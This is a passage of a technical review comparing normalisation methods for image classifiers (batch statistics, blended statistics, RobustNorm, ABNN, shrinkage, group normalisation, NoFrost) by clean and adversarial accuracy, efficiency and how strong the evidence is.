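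The operator could instead run each image through both sets and take a weighted average of the outputs, which doubles the computation. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training*, tried this with a ResNet-26 on ImageNet. With all the weight on the clean set, clean accuracy was 69.7% and robust accuracy was 0% under one of AutoAttack's component attacks. Putting 90% of the weight on the adversarial set raised robust accuracy to 6.3% but lowered clean accuracy to 57.1%.

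Using the adversarial set of normalisation layers for every image avoids both choosing between sets and running a second pass. Xie and Yuille's network, used this way, had 2.1 points more clean accuracy and 0.9 points less robust accuracy than when it was trained only on attacked images, so the second set of layers made little difference.

### Fixed companions

An operator can protect users by processing each request in a batch with trusted images. Using the same K images every time also makes the answer repeatable, but the normalisation layer then removes very little of an attack.

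Suppose the companions' activations in a channel have mean μ_F and the request has activation h. The batch mean is (K·μ_F + h) / (K + 1), and subtracting it from h leaves

h − batch mean = K/(K + 1) · (h − μ_F)

If an attack raises h by d, the layer removes only d/(K + 1), which is half the shift with one companion but about 3% with 31.

With many companion images, the result approaches h − μ_F, the same result that stored statistics computed from those K images would give. With few, the layer removes more of the attack but also the same fraction of the image's own signal, so no value of K gives an advantage.

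The operator could use attacked images as the companions, so that μ_F includes any shift that attacks share. That amounts to computing the statistics in advance from attacked images, except that the service repeats the computation for every request.

### Blending with a single input

Blended statistics give almost the same result as fixed companions without the extra images. If the stored statistics count as 16 images (pseudo-samples) in Schneider and colleagues' rule and the batch is a single input, then

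w = 16 / (16 + 1) = 0.94

and the layer removes 1/17, or about 6%, of the input's own shift. A shift of 0.8 standard deviations falls to 0.75. The blended mean is the one that 16 fixed companions would give if their mean equalled the stored one, but the service processes one image instead of 17. The answer depends only on that image and the stored values, so it is repeatable and no other user can affect it.

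Even this small correction helped with natural corruptions. Blending in the statistics of a single image cut a ResNet-50's error score from 76.7 to 71.4. Small corrections may add up over dozens of layers, and the blend also adjusts the variance, which noise and blur change. Schneider and colleagues did not test adversarial attacks, and an attacker can compute gradients through the blend as easily as through stored statistics.

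Larger shifts need much more weight on the test images. Nandy and colleagues varied the weight for an adversarially trained ResNet-50, using batches of 512 ImageNet images with heavy Gaussian noise:

| Weight w on stored statistics | Accuracy on noisy images (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 2.1 |
| 0.7 | 20.6 |
| 0.5 | 41.1 |
| 0.3 | 43.5 |
| 0 | 44.8 |

A weight of 0.94 would have recovered almost none of the lost accuracy. With 16 pseudo-samples, it takes 16 real images to reach a weight of 0.5. A single pseudo-sample would give 0.5 with one image, but the layer would then also remove half of that image's own signal.

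Blending stored statistics with those of 8 real images brought Schneider and colleagues' error score down to 65.0, close to the 62.2 they reached with very large batches. But the operator has to wait for the batch to fill, and malicious inputs in it regain some influence over the other predictions.

### RobustNorm

RobustNorm, which Awais and colleagues propose as a replacement for batch normalisation, is the variant described earlier that tolerates small batches. Leaving out the learned scale and shift, it computes

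y = (x − μ) / r^p

where r is the channel's range and p is 0.2. Awais and colleagues chose this value because training converged faster with it, and later found that other values gave higher robust accuracy. The mean μ can come from the batch or from storage, but r always comes from the inputs being processed.

They trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNet with each kind of layer and attacked each network under the same 0.008 limit as in their other ImageNet tests.

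| Layer | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation, stored statistics | 62.9 | 4.4 |
| RobustNorm, batch mean | 61.6 | 20.5 |
| RobustNorm, stored mean | 61.8 | 18.7 |

Correcting shifted statistics doesn't easily explain the result with a stored mean. A stored mean can't remove a shift that attacked images share, yet nearly all of the gain remained. Dividing by r^0.2 also corrects little. If an attack doubled every activation in a channel, ordinary batch statistics would cancel the change, but RobustNorm's output would still grow by 74%. The gain must have come mainly from something else, such as different weights after training or an attack that worked poorly on this layer.

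Awais and colleagues don't rule out that their attacks were too weak. They used five standard attacks, none designed for RobustNorm, and don't say whether the gradients included each image's effect on r. That effect passes only through the largest and smallest activations, so the gradients may be misleading. On CIFAR-10, a normally trained ResNet-38 with RobustNorm and a stored mean scored 72.5% under PGD but 31.0% under the Carlini–Wagner attack. The two attacks limit changes to the image differently, so the gap doesn't prove that PGD failed. Still, a PGD score that high without adversarial training should be checked with an adaptive attack before anyone relies on it.

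RobustNorm with a stored mean can process a single image, using the range over that image's positions. In a shared batch, however, other users' images also affect the range. If the range is usually 8 and a malicious image stretches it to 100, everyone's output in that channel shrinks by 40%. The operator could prevent this by processing each image separately or by storing the range as well, but Awais and colleagues tested only a stored mean.

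### Statistics from a second network

Lo and Patel call their two-network defence the Adaptive Batch Normalization Network, or ABNN. Both networks process the request. In each adaptive layer, the main network normalises its activations with their own mean and standard deviation, then gives them the mean and standard deviation from the second network:

adjusted activation = σ₂ · (x − μ₁) / σ₁ + μ₂

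Subscript 1 marks the main network and subscript 2 marks the second one. If the main network's channel has mean 3 and standard deviation 2, and the second network supplies mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, an activation of 5 becomes 1.5. The layer then applies a scale and shift that also depend on the second network's activations.

The formulas describe a single input, so ABNN appears to need no batch. If so, its answers are repeatable and other inputs can't affect them. But it needs a second network for every request. Lo and Patel count the two networks as needing equal computation, which doubles the total at inference. Training takes a quarter as much computation as adversarial training with a five-step attack.

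ABNN also beat a defence based on adversarial training in one test of recognising actions in videos, where the attacker could alter a rectangle covering 10% of the frame. ABNN scored 24.4%, compared with 13.6% for the adversarially trained defence and 7.0% for an undefended network. When the attacker could instead change every pixel by up to 1/255, the adversarially trained defence did better, scoring 58.6% to ABNN's 43.4%.

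Lo and Patel argue that the second network's statistics stay fairly clean because an attacker concentrates on the main network. An attacker who knows the defence can target those statistics, but Lo and Patel don't report such an attack. They also used only five PGD steps, and the number of steps can matter a lot. One of Xie and Yuille's adversarially trained networks scored 38.1% after 10 steps and 2.1% after 2,000.

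### Shrinkage estimates

Another approach is to try to estimate the statistics more accurately. James–Stein shrinkage pulls many estimated averages slightly towards a common value, which can reduce their total squared error. Ivolgina, Fletcher and Vemuri (2025) apply it to batch normalisation in *Admissibility of Stein Shrinkage for Batch Normalization in the Presence of Adversarial Attacks*. They multiply all the channel means by a factor that pulls them towards zero, and add to each variance a small fraction of the geometric mean of the channels' variances.

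There is a proof that shrinkage still reduces the error under attack, but it models the attack as random noise that averages zero and is independent of the data. Real attacks depend on the image. Noise that averages zero also has no common shift, which is the part of an attack that batch statistics are supposed to remove.

On CIFAR-10, a normally trained ResNet-9 scored between 0% and 0.2% under PGD with a limit of 0.03. With shrinkage, it scored between 24.5% and 32.1%, depending on batch size. Each attack took five steps of 1/255, so it could move a pixel by only 0.02 from its starting point, less than the limit allows. A longer attack might have removed much of the gain.

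The formula also seems too weak to produce such a large effect. With n activations in a channel, it adds at most about 4/n of the average variance to that channel's variance. A batch of 32 images with 16 × 16 positions has 8,192 activations per channel, so the addition is at most 0.05%. Yet with batches of 128, the network that shrank only its means scored 5.3%, and the one that also shrank its variances scored 24.5%. Ivolgina and colleagues trained the networks separately and tuned the learning rate for each method, so differences in training may explain more of the gain than the estimates do.

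The paper doesn't state whether the network uses stored or batch statistics at inference. Shrinkage could work with either. If the operator computes the shrunken values in advance, the network needs no batch and runs as fast as before. If the network computes them from each batch, all the problems of shared batches return.

### Group normalisation

Group normalisation splits an image's channels into groups and computes a mean and variance for each group over its channels and positions. Like layer normalisation, which treats all the channels as one group, it never uses other images. It computes these statistics for every request, so engineers can't fold it into a convolution.

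The main advantage of batch-free normalisation appears when a network trains on clean and attacked images together. Xie and Yuille trained a ResNet-152 this way with batch normalisation and another with batch-free normalisation, then compared both with a batch-normalised network trained only on attacked images.

| Layer and training images | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
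| Batch normalisation, clean and attacked | not reported | 20.9 |
| Batch normalisation, attacked only | 62.3 | 39.2 |
| Group normalisation, clean and attacked | 67.5 | 39.0 |

Group normalisation matched the best robust accuracy in this table and gained 5.2 points of clean accuracy. The attack was thorough, because increasing it from 500 to 2,000 steps lowered accuracy by only 0.5 points.

Batch statistics still did better than the alternatives on natural corruptions. Schneider and colleagues measured a ResNet-50's error score with batch normalisation as 62.2 using batch statistics and 76.7 using stored statistics. The score was 72.4 with group normalisation and 72.0 with Fixup, which uses no normalisation. A busy service where noise and blur are the main concern would lose accuracy by switching from batch statistics to group normalisation.

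### Removing normalisation altogether

NoFrost, the method that Wang, Zhang and colleagues propose, trains a network without normalisation layers on clean and attacked images. It keeps the activations at a reasonable size by standardising the weights instead:

standardised weight = g · (W − mean of W) / (standard deviation of W · √N)

The mean and standard deviation are calculated over all the weights that feed one output, and g is a fixed number. The scaling makes sense only if N is the number of those weights, though Wang, Zhang and colleagues describe it as the batch size. An output adds up N terms, so dividing each weight by √N keeps the variance of the sum from growing with N. None of this depends on the test images, so engineers can compute the final weights once, before deployment.

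The comparison used ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with a perturbation limit of 8/255. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that also rewards the network for producing similar outputs for an image and its attacked version.

| Network and training | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD accuracy (%) | AutoAttack accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation, normal training | 76.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Batch normalisation, adversarial training | 59.3 | 13.6 | 6.2 |
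| Batch normalisation, TRADES | 49.3 | 14.8 | 6.7 |
| No normalisation, normal training | 75.0 | 0.0 | not reported |
| No normalisation, adversarial training (NoFrost) | 74.1 | 22.5 | 9.4 |

Without normalisation layers, the normally trained network still scored 0% under PGD. Removing the layers and training adversarially lowered clean accuracy by only 2 points compared with ordinary training. The gain in robustness was smaller under a fast version of AutoAttack, which is a stronger attack. NoFrost still misclassified more than nine in ten images, and its accuracy was only 3 points higher than that of the network with batch normalisation. With perturbations limited to 4/255, NoFrost's accuracy was 66.1% on clean images and 36.1% under a 50-step PGD attack, compared with 60.2% and 31.9% for an earlier adversarial training method.

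The comparison leaves out batch normalisation trained only on attacked images, which nearly doubled robust accuracy in Xie and Yuille's experiments. That baseline might have closed the gap in robustness, although its clean accuracy would probably have been even lower. Xie and Yuille also found that mixing clean and attacked images when training with batch normalisation was harmless at a limit of 8/255, whereas Wang, Zhang and colleagues found a large loss of clean accuracy at the same limit.

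Switching to group normalisation or NoFrost requires training a new network. That network has no batch normalisation layers, so it cannot use batch statistics later.

### The options compared

The table includes ordinary batch statistics for reference. "Repeatable" ignores rounding differences, and the last column concerns evidence of robustness to adversarial inputs.

| Option | Batch needed at inference | Repeatable answer | Exposure to companions | Extra computation at inference | Quality of evidence |
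|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch statistics | Yes | No | Full | Statistics for each batch | Fair: AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 found a small gain for a normally trained network and a loss for a robust one |
| Stored statistics with adversarial training | No | Yes | None | None | Strong: many networks tested with AutoAttack, some with adaptive attacks |
| Statistics computed in advance from attacked images | No | Yes | None | None | Good: strong attacks found almost no gain |
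| Randomised smoothing with statistics from noisy images | No | Yes, if the noise is fixed | None | Up to 100,000 passes per image | Strong: a mathematical guarantee, but only for small changes |
| Separate clean and adversarial sets, averaged | No | Yes | None | One more pass | Good: strong attacks show the usual trade-off |
| Fixed companions | Supplied by the operator | Yes | None | K more images per request | No attack tests; the arithmetic predicts little benefit |
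| Blended statistics, single input | No | Yes | None | Small | Tests on natural corruptions only |
| Blended statistics, shared batch | Yes | No | Reduced | Statistics for each batch | No measurements of robust accuracy |
| RobustNorm with a stored mean | No | Only if processed alone | Through the range | Small | Weak: standard attacks only |
| ABNN | Apparently not | Apparently yes | Apparently none | About double | Limited: five-step attacks through both networks |
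| Shrinkage estimates | Not stated | Only with stored values | None with stored values | None with stored values | Weak: short attacks and separately tuned networks |
| Group normalisation with adversarial training | No | Yes | None | Small | Good: 2,000-step PGD, but aimed at one random class |
| NoFrost | No | Yes | None | None | Good: AutoAttack, but one important baseline is missing |
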